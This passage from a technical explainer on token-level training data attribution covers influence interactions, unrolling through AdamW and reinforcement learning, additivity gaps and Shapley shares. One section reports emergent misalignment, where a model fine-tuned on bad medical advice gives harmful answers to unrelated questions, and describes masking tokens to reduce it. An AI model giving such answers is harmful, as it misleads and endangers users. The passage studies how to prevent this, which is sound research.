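Dropping only token 1 lowers the query's gain by 0.225, and dropping only token 2 lowers it by 0.445, for a sum of 0.670. Dropping both lowers it by 0.700, and the difference of 0.030 is the pair term.

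The pair term depends on the square of the learning rate. At a rate of 0.01 it is only −0.0003, while the first-order total is 0.08. But a long sequence has many pairs (130,816 for 512 tokens), and their terms can add up. If 512 tokens with similar gradients had produced the same step, pair terms would account for almost all of the 0.1 lost to curvature.

Dropping one small token from a large step reduces f by approximately η q_end·g_t, where q_end = q + ηH_f g is the query gradient at the end of the step. Here q_end is (0.6, 1.8), which gives reductions of 0.18 and 0.42 for the two tokens. The actual reductions are larger because these tokens are not small.

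Negative curvature is common when the query is a log-probability, because a probability can't exceed 1. Suppose an answer has one rival and a probability of 0.5. Each of two training tokens would raise the answer's logit by 1 relative to the rival's. Either token alone raises the answer's log-probability by 0.380, but together they raise it by 0.566, which is less than the 0.760 you get by adding their separate effects. The log of a softmax probability never curves upwards as the logits change, but the network's inner layers can add curvature of either sign, so two tokens can also reinforce each other.

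Tokens with perpendicular gradients can interact too. If g_2 were (0, 2) and H_f had the rows (−1, −0.5) and (−0.5, −1), the dot product g_1·g_2 would be zero but the pair term would still be −0.03.

### Second-order influence for groups of examples

Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, introduced second-order terms to predict the effect of removing a group of training examples. They treated the query as linear and expanded the optimal weights to second order instead. Let M be the curvature of the whole training loss and C_j the part that example j supplies. Apart from some factors that depend on the group's size, the predicted fall in the query is

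Σ_k q·M⁻¹g_k + Σ_j Σ_k q·M⁻¹C_jM⁻¹g_k

The single sum is the ordinary influence score of the group. The double sum corrects for the lost curvature of the removed examples.

This is the next term in a series that adds up to the Newton prediction discussed earlier. In the refitting example, where M had the rows (11, 2) and (2, 5), the ordinary score for removing both tokens was 0.863, the second-order formula gives 1.61, and the Newton prediction was 8. The second-order formula is therefore a good correction only when the group supplies a small part of the curvature in each direction.

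On logistic regression, the correction helped most when the weights moved far. When Basu and colleagues removed a random half of a set of handwritten digits, the correction improved the score's correlation with the results of retraining by more than 55 percent. The gain was slight for small random groups. It was at least 15 percent at every group size when the digits came from a single class, because removing them pulls the weights in one direction. On a small neural network, neither the ordinary score nor the corrected one correlated significantly with the results of retraining, and both underestimated the effects of removal.

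*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* instead keeps the first-order estimate of the weights and expands the query to second order. With u_k = M⁻¹g_k, the interaction between examples j and k is

u_jᵀH_f u_k

This is the pair term from the single step, with inverse curvature applied to both gradients.

A pair of near-duplicate tokens is the motivating case. Suppose the one-step example had two copies of token 1. One copy alone would raise the query by 0.255, and both together would raise it by 0.42, less than the 0.51 obtained by adding their separate effects. Dropping one copy would therefore reduce the increase by only 0.165. First-order scores give each copy 0.3, so they overstate what the second copy adds.

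For classifiers, the interaction is a product of two factors, much like those in the output-layer formula. One compares the two prediction errors, and the other compares the inputs, weighted by curvature. Similar inputs with the same label tend to be redundant, while similar inputs with different labels tend to help more together than the sum of their separate effects. Predicting a token is classification over the vocabulary, so the same should be true of tokens in similar contexts. Two occurrences of "cat" after "the" would be partly redundant, whereas "cat" and "dog" in slightly different contexts could teach the model to tell the contexts apart.

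The paper tested the method on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network. Each group contained an example and its nearest neighbours, usually 400 examples in all, which were similar but not duplicates. The estimates were compared with the results of retraining without the group. The new estimator had the highest rank correlation with retraining in all six cases, exceeding that of first-order influence by as much as 0.67. Adding Basu and colleagues' correction to the new estimator either changed little or made it much worse. The paper's explanation is that a neural network's optimal weights need not vary smoothly as examples are down-weighted, whereas a held-out loss is a smooth function of the network's weights.

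The second test involved choosing 5 percent of about 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, separately for each of seven tasks. The method picked examples one at a time and penalised each candidate for its overlap with those already chosen. The average scores were 66.9 for this method, 63.0 for random selection, 61.2 for LESS and 57.3 for the same influence scores without the interaction term. On grade-school maths, leaving out the interaction term lowered the score from 52.7 to 19.4. The greedy selection itself took about 50 seconds per task, so the interaction term added almost no computing time. This is strong evidence that redundancy matters for data selection, although two methods based on text similarity did better on the maths task, at about 58.

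Both methods deal with whole examples, and neither paper tests them on tokens. But the algebra only requires the loss to be a sum of terms, so it also applies to tokens if we replace each example's gradient and curvature with a token's.

### A second step on the same sequence

Training usually visits a sequence's subject matter more than once, and sometimes the sequence itself. The second visit finds different gradients. Let H_t be the matrix of second derivatives of log p(token t | earlier text). After a step along g, token t's gradient is approximately g_t + ηH_t g. Two steps on the two-token sequence therefore move the weights by

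2η(g_1 + g_2) + η²(H_1g_1 + H_2g_2 + H_1g_2 + H_2g_1)

plus terms of order η³. The term H_1g_2 describes how the first step on token 2 changes token 1's gradient, and H_2g_1 describes the reverse. These cross terms appear even if the query is exactly linear.

For an example, keep the query linear and the learning rate at 0.1, and let

H_1 = −g_1g_1ᵀ/3 and H_2 = −g_2g_2ᵀ/3

Each token's gradient then keeps its direction but shrinks as the model learns to predict the token. The first step gives shares of 0.3 and 0.5. After it, token 1's gradient has 60 percent of its original length and token 2's has 73 percent, so the second step gives 0.18 and 0.367. Adding up both steps, and repeating the calculation with one token dropped from both, gives:

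| Tokens kept | Token 1's share | Token 2's share | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.480 | 0.867 | 1.347 |
| Token 1 only | 0.510 | none | 0.510 |
| Token 2 only | none | 0.917 | 0.917 |

The shares add up to the total in every row, so the sum property holds. Independence fails, because token 1's share rises from 0.48 to 0.51 when we drop token 2. Removal additivity also fails. Dropping token 1 lowers the total by 0.430 and dropping token 2 lowers it by 0.837, which add up to 1.267, but dropping both lowers it by 1.347. The cross terms H_1g_2 and H_2g_1 account for the 0.08 difference, contributing 0.03 and 0.05 respectively.

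TracIn would give these shares if it saved a checkpoint at every step. They correctly divide the actual gain. But dropping token 1 reduces the gain by 0.430, about a tenth less than that token's share, because the model then has more left to learn from token 2.

The order of training matters for the same reason. Suppose the two tokens come from different sequences and train the model in separate steps:

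| Schedule | Token 1 | Token 2 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in one step | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| Token 1, then token 2 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.750 |
| Token 2, then token 1 | 0.270 | 0.500 | 0.770 |

Whichever token comes second finds its gradient already 10 percent shorter. The final weights of the two separate schedules differ by

η²(H_1g_2 − H_2g_1)

plus terms of order η³. Swapping two neighbouring steps therefore has a small effect when the learning rate is small. Over a long run, though, a token can come before or after a very large number of others, and its share depends on where it fell. None of this order is visible in a single batch, since all the tokens in a batch use the same weights.

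### Unrolling a training run

We can follow a change at one step through everything that happens later. Deng and colleagues credit the basic formula to a 2019 paper by Hara, Nitanda and Maehara on cleaning training data. Suppose we drop token t from step k of a run that ends just before step T, and leave every other step's data alone. For plain gradient descent, the predicted fall in the final query is

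η_k q·(I − η_{T−1}L_{T−1}) … (I − η_{k+1}L_{k+1}) g_t

where q is the query gradient at the end of the run, g_t is the token's gradient at step k, and L_j is the Hessian of the training loss at step j. Without the factors in brackets, this would be a dot product between a gradient from step k and one from the end.

Each factor describes how one later step changes the displacement caused by removing the token. In a direction where the loss has curvature λ, the step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is 0.01, about 37 percent of the displacement is left after 100 steps. If the curvature is zero, the displacement stays the same, and if it is negative, the displacement grows.

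In the two-step example, we can drop each token from the first step only. The later step has the Hessian −(H_1 + H_2), and the formula gives effects of 0.160 for dropping token 1 and 0.387 for dropping token 2. Immediately after the first step, the effects were 0.300 and 0.500. The second step partly makes up for the dropped token because tokens have larger gradients when the model has learned less from them.

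The two effects add up to 0.547, exactly the effect of dropping the whole first step. The formula is linear in g_t, so the token shares for a given step always add up to the step's total. Multiplying backwards from the query lets us compute them with little computation. The query gradient (1, 2) becomes (0.533, 1.667) after passing back through the second step, and each first-step token's share is the dot product of its gradient with this vector, times the learning rate. One backward pass through the run gives a vector for every step, which can be reused for all the tokens in that step.

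But the factors come from the recorded run, whose path depends on every token. If we removed token 2 from both steps, token 1's share of the first step would rise from 0.160 to 0.210. A token can also interact with itself. Dropping token 1 from only the first step worsens the result by 0.16 and dropping it from only the second worsens it by 0.18, but dropping it from both worsens it by 0.43. Adding up the effects of deleting a word's loss term from each epoch separately therefore doesn't give the effect of deleting it from every epoch.

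The Hessians in a large model also have to be approximated. Deng and colleagues use an efficient version of the formula that replaces each Hessian with the average outer product of the examples' gradients. For text, that matrix is an empirical Fisher built from whole sequences, so it includes the cross terms between tokens described earlier. The token shares still add up to the sequence's estimated total, but the approximation could distort the shares even where it estimates the total well.

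### How accurate is unrolling with AdamW?

Deng and colleagues' AdamW-influence applies the same idea to AdamW. It must track changes in the weights, the momentum and the average of squared gradients together. Dropping a gradient changes both stored averages as Liu and Li describe, but AdamW-influence keeps only the linear part of the change in the average of squared gradients. The change in the weights then alters every later gradient, and each altered gradient feeds into both averages.

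These updates are all linear in g_t, so AdamW-influence scores also split exactly among tokens. The linear part still contains the full batch gradient, so a token's share depends on the rest of its batch. The omitted part is quadratic in the dropped gradient, so it contains the cross terms between dropped tokens.

To test the scores on language models, Deng and colleagues left each of 50 random training examples out of one update, then compared the ranking by score with the ranking by actual change in the final loss. They trained GPT-2 for three epochs on blocks of Wikipedia text and Llama 3.2-1B for one epoch on 512 instructions, each at three learning rates. The table shows rank correlations for AdamW-influence, with those for the formula that assumes plain gradient descent in brackets:

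| Run | Highest rate | Middle rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 512 blocks of 128 tokens | 0.73 (0.37) | 0.83 (0.43) | 0.84 (0.48) |
| GPT-2, 512 blocks of 256 tokens | 0.67 (0.32) | 0.79 (0.38) | 0.81 (0.42) |
| GPT-2, 1,024 blocks of 256 tokens | 0.33 (0.16) | 0.47 (0.22) | 0.79 (0.39) |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 512 instructions | 0.28 (0.16) | 0.34 (0.20) | 0.67 (0.33) |

The rates were 0.0001, 0.00005 and 0.00001 for GPT-2, and 0.000006, 0.000002 and 0.0000005 for Llama.

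Accounting for AdamW roughly doubles the correlation in most cells. A control experiment on digit classifiers supports the explanation that the formula has to match the optimiser. When the classifiers were trained with plain gradient descent, the plain formula correlated better than AdamW-influence. For one small network at a learning rate of 0.0001, the correlations were 0.94 for the plain formula and 0.45 for AdamW-influence.

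The correlations also fall as the learning rate rises. This is expected of a first-order method, because a larger step takes the weights further from the path on which the slopes were computed. On the small digit network, the correlation for AdamW-influence fell from 0.95 at a learning rate of 0.000001 to 0.04 at 0.01.

Errors also accumulate over later steps. Deng and colleagues measured this directly on the digit classifiers and found that the error for an example grew with the number of training steps still to come. Examples near the end of training had small errors, and AdamW-influence ranked them almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested. Two GPT-2 runs in the table suggest the same for language models. Doubling the number of blocks from 512 to 1,024 lengthens the run from 48 steps to 96. At the highest learning rate, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.33, while at the lowest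 it barely changed. This evidence is weaker than the direct test because the longer run also used more varied text.

Some of the error on language models has other causes, including the gradient clipping in the Llama runs. To save memory, Deng and colleagues also ran the calculation on small random subsets of the weights and averaged the results of ten such runs.

To tell which examples have unreliable scores, Deng and colleagues derived a rough size for the error that each later step adds to weight i:

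η (|Δ|²/√v_i + (LΔ)_i²/v_i)

where Δ is the predicted change in all the weights at that step. On the digit classifiers, this estimate had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors, without any retraining. It also shows where interactions between tokens would enter. Δ is a sum of token contributions, so its squares contain products of different tokens' contributions. The error that unrolling leaves out is therefore partly made of the interaction terms.

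Deng and colleagues selected data during training by predicting the query's value a few steps ahead instead of at the end of training. A longer horizon includes more of an example's later effects but accumulates more error, and smaller steps allow a longer horizon. On the digit task, the best horizon they tried was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 steps at 0.001 and 25 steps at 0.0001. For Llama, looking 2 steps ahead worked at least as well as scoring examples over a complete run and then retraining on the best ones.

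### Reused and later rollouts in reinforcement learning

PPO and related algorithms create two kinds of delayed interaction between tokens. They usually make several passes over one batch of rollouts, so an early update changes the batch's gradients on later passes. The updated model then generates the next batch, so a token can also affect which text the model trains on.

Suppose, for example, that the query's answer depends on token 2, which has a probability of 0.5 and one alternative. The reward is 1 for token 2 and 0 for the alternative, with no baseline. An update on token 1 from another rollout moves the weights by (0.3, 0), which raises the probability of token 2 to about 0.65.

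If the algorithm now reuses an old rollout that contains token 2, that token's gradient is about 30 percent shorter, because the model assigns the token a higher probability than before. But its PPO ratio, which multiplies the gradient, has risen to about 1.3, so the two changes nearly cancel. With the usual clipping range, however, token 2 gets no gradient when its ratio is above 1.2, so the update on token 1 has completely removed token 2's contribution.

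If the model generates a new batch instead, the ratio resets to 1, but token 2 appears about 30 percent more often. Its gradient is still about 30 percent shorter, so on average the higher frequency nearly offsets the shorter gradient, as the ratio does on old text.

Liu and colleagues include both effects in RL-IF, an unrolled formula for online reinforcement learning. They drop one record from one update and follow the displacement Δ that this causes in the weights. During the remaining updates on the same batch, each update multiplies Δ by a factor of I − ηL, as before. In later rounds, each update also adds a sampling term. For a plain policy gradient with no clipping, the term is the average over the later records x of

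η A_x g_x (g_x·Δ_start)

where Δ_start is the displacement when the round's rollouts were generated. The dot product g_x·Δ_start measures how much more or less likely the model became to produce record x. The rest is the push that the record gives to the weights.

Both effects are linear in the dropped gradient, so RL-IF scores can also be divided among the tokens that contribute to it. The sampling term is an approximation because it uses the probability of an action in a given situation and leaves out how often that situation arises. In a language model, it would omit changes in how often the model writes the text before a token. Liu and colleagues derived the formula for plain gradient descent, but several of their experiments used Adam.

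A record's score can change sign when later training rounds are taken into account. In a simulated lunar-landing game, some records that stabilised the lander looked harmful after one round but turned out to be beneficial later. Single-round scores also tended to be too high for records from late in an episode. When Liu and colleagues kept the later rollouts fixed and compared scores with the effects of actually deleting records, TracIn did well one round ahead but missed the longer-term effects. RL-IF's accuracy declined slowly over five rounds.

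A method called RINSE uses the scores to filter data. It trains for up to five rounds, removes the records with the most harmful long-term scores, and trains again on the rest from the same starting point. On six control tasks, it needed on average 43 percent fewer rollouts than standard PPO to reach the same performance. In reducing toxic text from a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, it was more than three times as fast as standard training and more than twice as fast as the single-round filter from *A Snapshot of Influence*. RINSE leaves out the sampling term to save computation, so these gains come from accounting for the later updates.

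### The linear datamodeling score

A single record's effect is usually too small to measure against the randomness of reinforcement learning, so Liu and colleagues evaluated RL-IF on groups of records, using the linear datamodeling score. To compute it, one draws many random subsets of the training data, retrains the model with or without each subset, and records how the query changes. One also sums the method's scores for the records in each subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the measured changes. A method does well only if its sums put the subsets in roughly the right order, so the test assumes that effects are approximately additive.

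The tests used Ant and HalfCheetah, two tasks in which a simulated robot learns to run. Liu and colleagues removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 records from two rounds of training. They retrained 32 times for each subset, with new rollouts in the later round, and repeated everything with three random seeds:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
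| RL-IF without the sampling term | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF with the sampling term | 0.192 | 0.218 |

RL-IF did better than TracIn, but correlations of about 0.2 are low. Noise in the retraining probably explains some of the shortfall, and non-additive effects may explain some of it too.

The sampling term made almost no difference here. Liu and colleagues also prove that if the learning rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, and both it and the curvature are small enough, the term's relative contribution grows at most with the logarithm of the number of rounds. But the term isn't always negligible, as the two-option example suggests. On FrozenLake, a small grid game, they used a learning rate 50 times as high and compared scores with the effects of deleting single records. The correlation was 0.69 with the sampling term, 0.46 without it and 0.54 for TracIn. The last two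 figures have standard errors of about 0.16, so the advantage is likely but not certain. Reinforcement learning for language models normally uses low learning rates, which makes a small sampling effect more likely, but none of these tests measured the effect in a language model.

In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) report similarly modest scores for supervised fine-tuning of language models. They fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 100 random subsets of each of four instruction datasets. The average correlation was 0.11 for TracIn, 0.16 for LESS and 0.18 for the best influence-function method they tried.

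Their own method, AirRep, reached 0.26. It replaces gradients with a text encoder trained on the results of many small fine-tuning runs. It scores a group of examples by taking a weighted average of their individual scores, with more weight on large positive or negative scores. The weights add up to 1, so adding a strongly relevant example reduces the weight of all the others. Each example's contribution to the group's score therefore depends on the other examples in the group.

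With equal weights, AirRep's correlation was 0.20, so the unequal weights added about 0.06. This gain is consistent with examples interacting, but training with the unequal weights also improved the encoder, so the gain can't be attributed to interaction alone. Adding similar weights to the influence-function method without further training helped only slightly.

A method can also get a high linear datamodeling score despite strong interactions, because randomly removed subsets rarely include every copy of anything. Suppose a phrase occurs in ten training sequences and any one of them is enough to teach it. If each test removes a random half of the data, all ten sequences disappear in about one test in a thousand. The other tests would show almost no effect of removing the phrase, so a method that gave it a score near zero would do almost as well in the evaluation. The groups of nearest neighbours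 in the interaction-aware study are a harder test because they remove similar examples together.

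## How can the interaction be measured and shared out?

Measuring the interaction between tokens needs a more direct test than the linear datamodeling score. Let D(S) be the fall in the query when we drop the loss terms of a set S of tokens, and D(t) the fall when we drop token t alone. The additivity gap is

gap(S) = D(S) − Σ_{t in S} D(t)

Removal additivity holds when the gap is zero for every set. The versions of the running example have these gaps:

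| Case | Separate falls, added up | Fall from dropping both | Gap | Gap as part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| One finite step, curved query | 0.670 | 0.700 | 0.030 | 4% |
| Two steps on the same sequence | 1.267 | 1.347 | 0.080 | 6% |
| Adam's first step | 2 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Clipped step | 0.764 | 4 | 3.236 | 81% |

A positive gap means the tokens partly replace each other, so dropping one does less harm while the other is there. A negative gap means they depend on each other. For example, if neither token did anything alone but the two together raised the query by 8, dropping either or both would lower it by 8, and the gap would be −8.

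If tokens interact only in pairs, the gap for a set is minus the sum of its pair terms. Ten tokens have 45 pairs and 20 tokens have 190, so doubling a set of similar tokens should roughly quadruple the gap. Faster growth would suggest interactions among three or more tokens. Pair terms of opposite sign can cancel, so a set with zero gap can still have subsets with nonzero gaps.

### A test from one checkpoint

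The test needs a saved checkpoint, one training batch and a query:

1. Restore the weights and the optimiser state, including the momentum, Adam's average of squares and the step count. Fix the random seed if the model uses dropout.
2. Take the full training step and record the query's log-probability. Do this twice, to see how much the result varies by itself.
3. Restore everything, set one token's loss weight to zero, and take the step again. Leave the text and the length divisor unchanged. Repeat for each token in the set.
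4. Restore everything once more, set all of the set's weights to zero, and take the step.
5. Compare each single fall with the token's share, and the fall for the set with the sum of the single falls.
6. Continue every run on the same later batches in the same order, and repeat the comparison as training goes on.

Both comparisons in step 5 are necessary. In the earlier Muon example with stored momentum, dropping either token or both changed nothing, so the gap was zero, but the frozen-denominator shares were still wrong.

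Repeating the test without clipping, or with plain gradient steps instead of Adam, would show whether either one contributes to a gap. The choice of tokens also matters. Random sets would probably give small gaps, while repeated phrases and near-synonyms would probably give larger ones because they are the most likely to replace one another.

Rounding makes the gap harder to measure in practice. For a set of k tokens, the query's value after the full step is counted k − 1 times in the gap, so any rounding error in it is multiplied by k − 1. With 100 tokens, an error of 0.00001 shifts the gap by about 0.001, which could exceed the effect of a typical token.

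For plain gradient steps, we can guess the size of the gap in advance. Wang and colleagues found that first-order estimates of single steps on GPT-2 were usually within 10 percent of the actual change, and second-order estimates within 4 percent. In a batch with thousands of tokens, pairs of different tokens account for most of the second-order part, so the gap for dropping the whole batch should be at most about a tenth of the total. This estimate doesn't apply to Adam or clipping, which can produce much larger gaps.

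Step 6 is harder. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a suitable design in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They retrained each of four language models (1 to 7 billion parameters) from the same starting weights, with the same settings and data order, changing only how much selected examples counted, and measured how often the model declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting or doubling the 2.5 percent of examples with the most extreme influence scores had weak and unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Other example weights gave no consistent dose–response pattern either. If the effects of whole examples are this weak and unstable, the long-run effect of a single token may be too small to separate from noise, and the test may only be feasible for large blocks of tokens.

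No published study appears to have measured the additivity gap over tokens. Cheng and colleagues' experiments with real updates dropped tokens in sets, which gives the joint effect but not the separate effects to compare it with. A one-step test called tail-patch comes close for whole examples, but it adds data instead of dropping it. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* used it on a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts. One step on the top-ranked example changed a query's probability by 134 percent on average, and one step on the top 20 together changed it by 77 percent. These results are not clear evidence that additivity fails, because the test ignores whether the probability rose or fell and has no separate steps for the other 19 examples. If the step averages the loss over its examples, each also counts for less in the larger group.

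### Masking tokens to prevent misalignment

Several experiments have masked high-scoring tokens during training. The most striking concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow flawed data, such as bad medical advice, also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, asked which tokens in the bad advice were responsible. They started from a public 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the weight change that fine-tuning on the advice had produced in it. Each of 409,330 response tokens got the score

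log p(token t) with the weight change − log p(token t) without it

This is the forward-pass method that Grosse and colleagues use for predicted-token shares, but it uses the finished weight change instead of the query direction, and a full-sized shift instead of a tiny one. The signed scores add up to the change in the text's log-likelihood. The score doesn't depend on misalignment. A high score means only that fine-tuning made the token much more likely, and Masud and Parvez say that the score doesn't measure the effect of leaving the token out.

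They then fine-tuned smaller models on the same text with some tokens masked in the loss. A language model judged 800 answers from each to non-medical questions, with these rates of misaligned answers:

| Tokens masked | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Random 40 percent | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Top-scoring 40 percent | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The choice of which tokens stay in the loss clearly matters, but the reason is less clear. High-scoring tokens tend to be surprising, so masking them removes more of the loss than masking random tokens does. The student may therefore have become safer partly because it learned less. Its perplexity on held-out bad advice, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, was 12.5, compared with 6.3 after full fine-tuning.

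Masud and Parvez reply that the damage was selective. Compared with the random mask, perplexity rose 3.7-fold on words that express assurance or play down risk, such as "completely" and "safe", but only 1.3-fold on medical vocabulary. A random mask matched for surprise would be a fairer control, which they leave to future work. They also ran training only once for each condition.

The results don't show that token effects add up. The loss is an average over the unmasked tokens, so masking 40 percent of tokens gives each remaining one two-thirds more weight. If the effects were additive and the misalignment rate were proportional to their sum, the random mask would lower the Llama rate from 8.6 to about 5.2 percent without this reweighting, and the reweighting would bring it back to 8.6. The observed 8.0 percent is consistent with this, but also with the tokens being redundant, so that any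 60 percent of them are enough. The 95 percent confidence interval, 2.9 to 14.8 percent, also includes 5.2.

Training another student with the bottom 60 percent of tokens masked would be a small test of additivity. Fine-tuning on all tokens gave a misalignment rate of 8.6 percent. Dropping every token is the same as not fine-tuning, which gave a rate of zero, so the whole effect is 8.6 points. Masking the top 40 percent lowered the rate by 8.2 points. If the effects add up, masking only the bottom 60 percent should lower it by 0.4 points, to 8.2 percent. If the rate fell to 2 percent instead, the two reductions would sum to 14.8 points. The gap between the whole effect and that sum would be −6.2 points, meaning that each group's effect depends on the other group. The top-40-percent result is compatible with both outcomes. The new condition and the existing ones would all need a fixed divisor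 and several random seeds.

### Penalising toxic tokens

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, scored tokens with the toxicity of a model's output as the query, which ties the score to the behaviour itself. Their score is

(q_toxic − q_safe)·M⁻¹g_t

where q_toxic and q_safe are average query gradients for toxic and harmless completions, and M is a fixed EK-FAC approximation to the curvature. These are predicted-token shares with a fixed matrix, so they split exactly. Subtracting the safe query removes the credit that common words get for helping with any text. In the running example without M, let (1, 2) be the toxic query and (1, 0) the safe one. Token 1 has a share of 3 for each, so its difference is 0, while token 2's is 5 − 1 = 4.

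Coalson and colleagues selected about 2 percent of a billion training tokens and retrained models from scratch. For a 410-million-parameter model, they took the highest toxicity score, from 0 to 1, among 25 completions of each prompt and averaged these scores over prompts. The average was 0.571 with ordinary training, 0.301 with the selected tokens masked, and 0.135 with a penalty for predicting them.

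The three results correspond to loss weights of 1, 0 and −1 on the selected tokens. If shares were fixed, toxicity would fall in a straight line as the weight drops, so the first step's fall of 0.270 would repeat and bring toxicity to 0.031. The second fall was only 0.166. Some flattening is inevitable because toxicity can't go below zero, but fixed shares can't describe what happened at stronger penalties, where toxicity rose above 0.8 and the models repeated tokens endlessly.

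The method for choosing tokens also suggests that the scores miss something. If the shares were correct and the effects additive, the best tokens to suppress would be those with the highest scores, but choosing tokens this way was ineffective in preliminary experiments. The final method favours documents with many high-scoring tokens and adds the neighbour on each side of each one. Toxicity was 0.44 without neighbours and 0.48 with two on each side. The total number of selected tokens was capped, so adding one neighbour on each side replaced some higher-scoring tokens with lower-scoring ones, yet it improved the result. Either the scores assign some of the effect to the wrong token or neighbouring tokens interact. An experiment that penalises tokens in groups can't distinguish these explanations.

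More than one set of tokens can also succeed. When Coalson and colleagues computed the scores with different models, the selected sets shared only 45 percent of their tokens on average, but changing the scoring model changed the retrained model's toxicity by at most 0.044.

### Scoring a document by its top tokens

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used token scores to find the documents that had taught a model a fact. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents were responsible. Their token scores are position shares computed layer by layer, so the scores don't measure the effect of deleting a token.

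In one setting, each fact had 50 documents, and decoy documents imitated the wording of the query. The plain dot product averaged over all tokens found 1 percent of the right documents. Averaging only the ten highest token scores in each document raised this to 30 percent.

Using the gradient of the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], also helped. It equals the ordinary token gradient divided by 1 − p, which undoes the shrinkage of gradients for predictable tokens. With this change alone, the method found 35 percent of the documents, and with both changes it found all of them.

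Neither change makes the score a better estimate of a training step. Log-odds scores still split exactly, but they describe a step on a loss the model never trained on. If the tokens in the running example had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, their shares would change from 3 and 5 to 6 and 50.

Averaging the top tokens creates an additivity gap in the score itself, because when we drop a top token, the next-highest one replaces it. If we keep only the highest share in the running example, the score is 5. Dropping token 1 changes nothing, dropping token 2 lowers the score by 2, and dropping both lowers it by 5, so the gap is 3.

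On FTRACE-TREX, an existing fact-tracing benchmark, Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained. With the log-odds loss, using only the top ten tokens raised or lowered the resulting drop in accuracy by at most six percentage points. By comparison, switching to log-odds had increased the drop from 8 to 40 percent for one attribution method. The top tokens are therefore good at locating a fact that takes up a few words, but there is much less evidence that they predict the effect of removing a document better than the full sum does.

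### Three ways to share an interaction

If a test finds a gap, any method of dividing influence among tokens has to account for it. A frozen rule holds the divisor or clipping factor at its value from the full step and splits what remains among the tokens. Leave-one-out measures the effect of dropping each token alone and leaves the gap as a remainder assigned to no token. Shapley values, from game theory, divide the interaction among the tokens.

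To define them, let v(S) be the query's gain from a step on only the tokens in S, minus its gain from a step on none of them. The subtraction keeps stored momentum and weight decay out of the shares. Now add the tokens one at a time. A token's Shapley value is the average, over every possible order, of

v(earlier tokens and t) − v(earlier tokens)

On Adam's first step, token 1 adds 1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its value is 0.5. Token 2 adds 3 or 2, so its value is 2.5. The three methods compare as follows:

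| Method | Adam's first step | Remainder | Clipped step | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen rule | 0.75 and 2.25 | 0 | 1.5 and 2.5 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 2 | 1 | −1 and 1.764 | 3.236 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 and 2.5 | 0 | 0.618 and 3.382 | 0 |

For two tokens, each token's Shapley value is its leave-one-out effect plus half the gap. This equal split follows from four conditions. Shares must add up to the total, tokens with the same effect in every group must get the same share, a token that never has any effect must get zero, and a token's share for a sum of queries must be the sum of its shares for the individual queries. Wang and colleagues explain that only the Shapley value meets all four.

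This makes it a principled way to give credit, but it doesn't predict what happens when we drop a token. Token 1 has a value of 0.5, yet dropping it from the Adam step has no effect. The values also depend on which other tokens are present. Without token 1, token 2's value rises from 2.5 to 3.

If a rule is already additive, like the Adam method of Ding and colleagues, its Shapley values are simply its own shares.

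Computing exact Shapley values requires the result for every subset of tokens, and 512 tokens have about 10^154 subsets. Sampling 100 random orders would still take 51,200 trial steps. Grouping the text into eight phrases reduces the exact calculation to 256 steps, but it gives shares for phrases instead of tokens.

When curvature is the only source of interaction, no trial steps are necessary. Wang and colleagues derive a closed form for whole examples from the second-order expansion of a plain gradient step. It needs only products of two gradients with the query's matrix of second derivatives, H_f. Applied to tokens, each pair's interaction divides equally and token t's share is

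η q·g_t + (η²/2) g_tᵀH_f g

Token t's share equals the dot product of η g_t with the vector q + (η/2)H_f g. To first order, this vector is the query gradient halfway through the step. In the finite-step example, that gradient is (0.8, 1.9), so the shares are 0.24 and 0.46, which add up to the actual gain of 0.70. We could therefore approximate all the tokens' shares at once by shifting the weights slightly along this midpoint gradient and measuring the change in each token's log-probability.

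We can also report the interaction separately instead of dividing it. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes the Shapley interaction index, which averages a pair's interaction over all groups of other examples that could be present. An index of zero means no net interaction. The Adam example has only these two tokens, so the index is 3 − 1 − 3 = −1, which is minus the gap. Reporting gains of 1 and 3 for the tokens alone and −1 for the pair lets a reader work out the result of any deletion. But a long sequence has too many pairs to list.

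### Bayesian influence for tokens

All the methods so far start from one set of weights. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* instead considers a cloud of weights around the trained ones, w*, in which each point w has a probability proportional to

exp(−total training loss at w − (γ/2)|w − w*|²)

The number γ controls how tightly the cloud stays around w*. Suppose we multiply one token's loss ℓ_t by a weight and ask how fast the average query over the cloud changes with that weight. At a weight of 1, the answer is exactly

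−Cov(ℓ_t, f)

where the covariance runs over the cloud. No Taylor expansion in the weights is necessary. The token scores add up exactly to the sequence's score, even in an estimate from a few samples, as long as every token uses the same ones.

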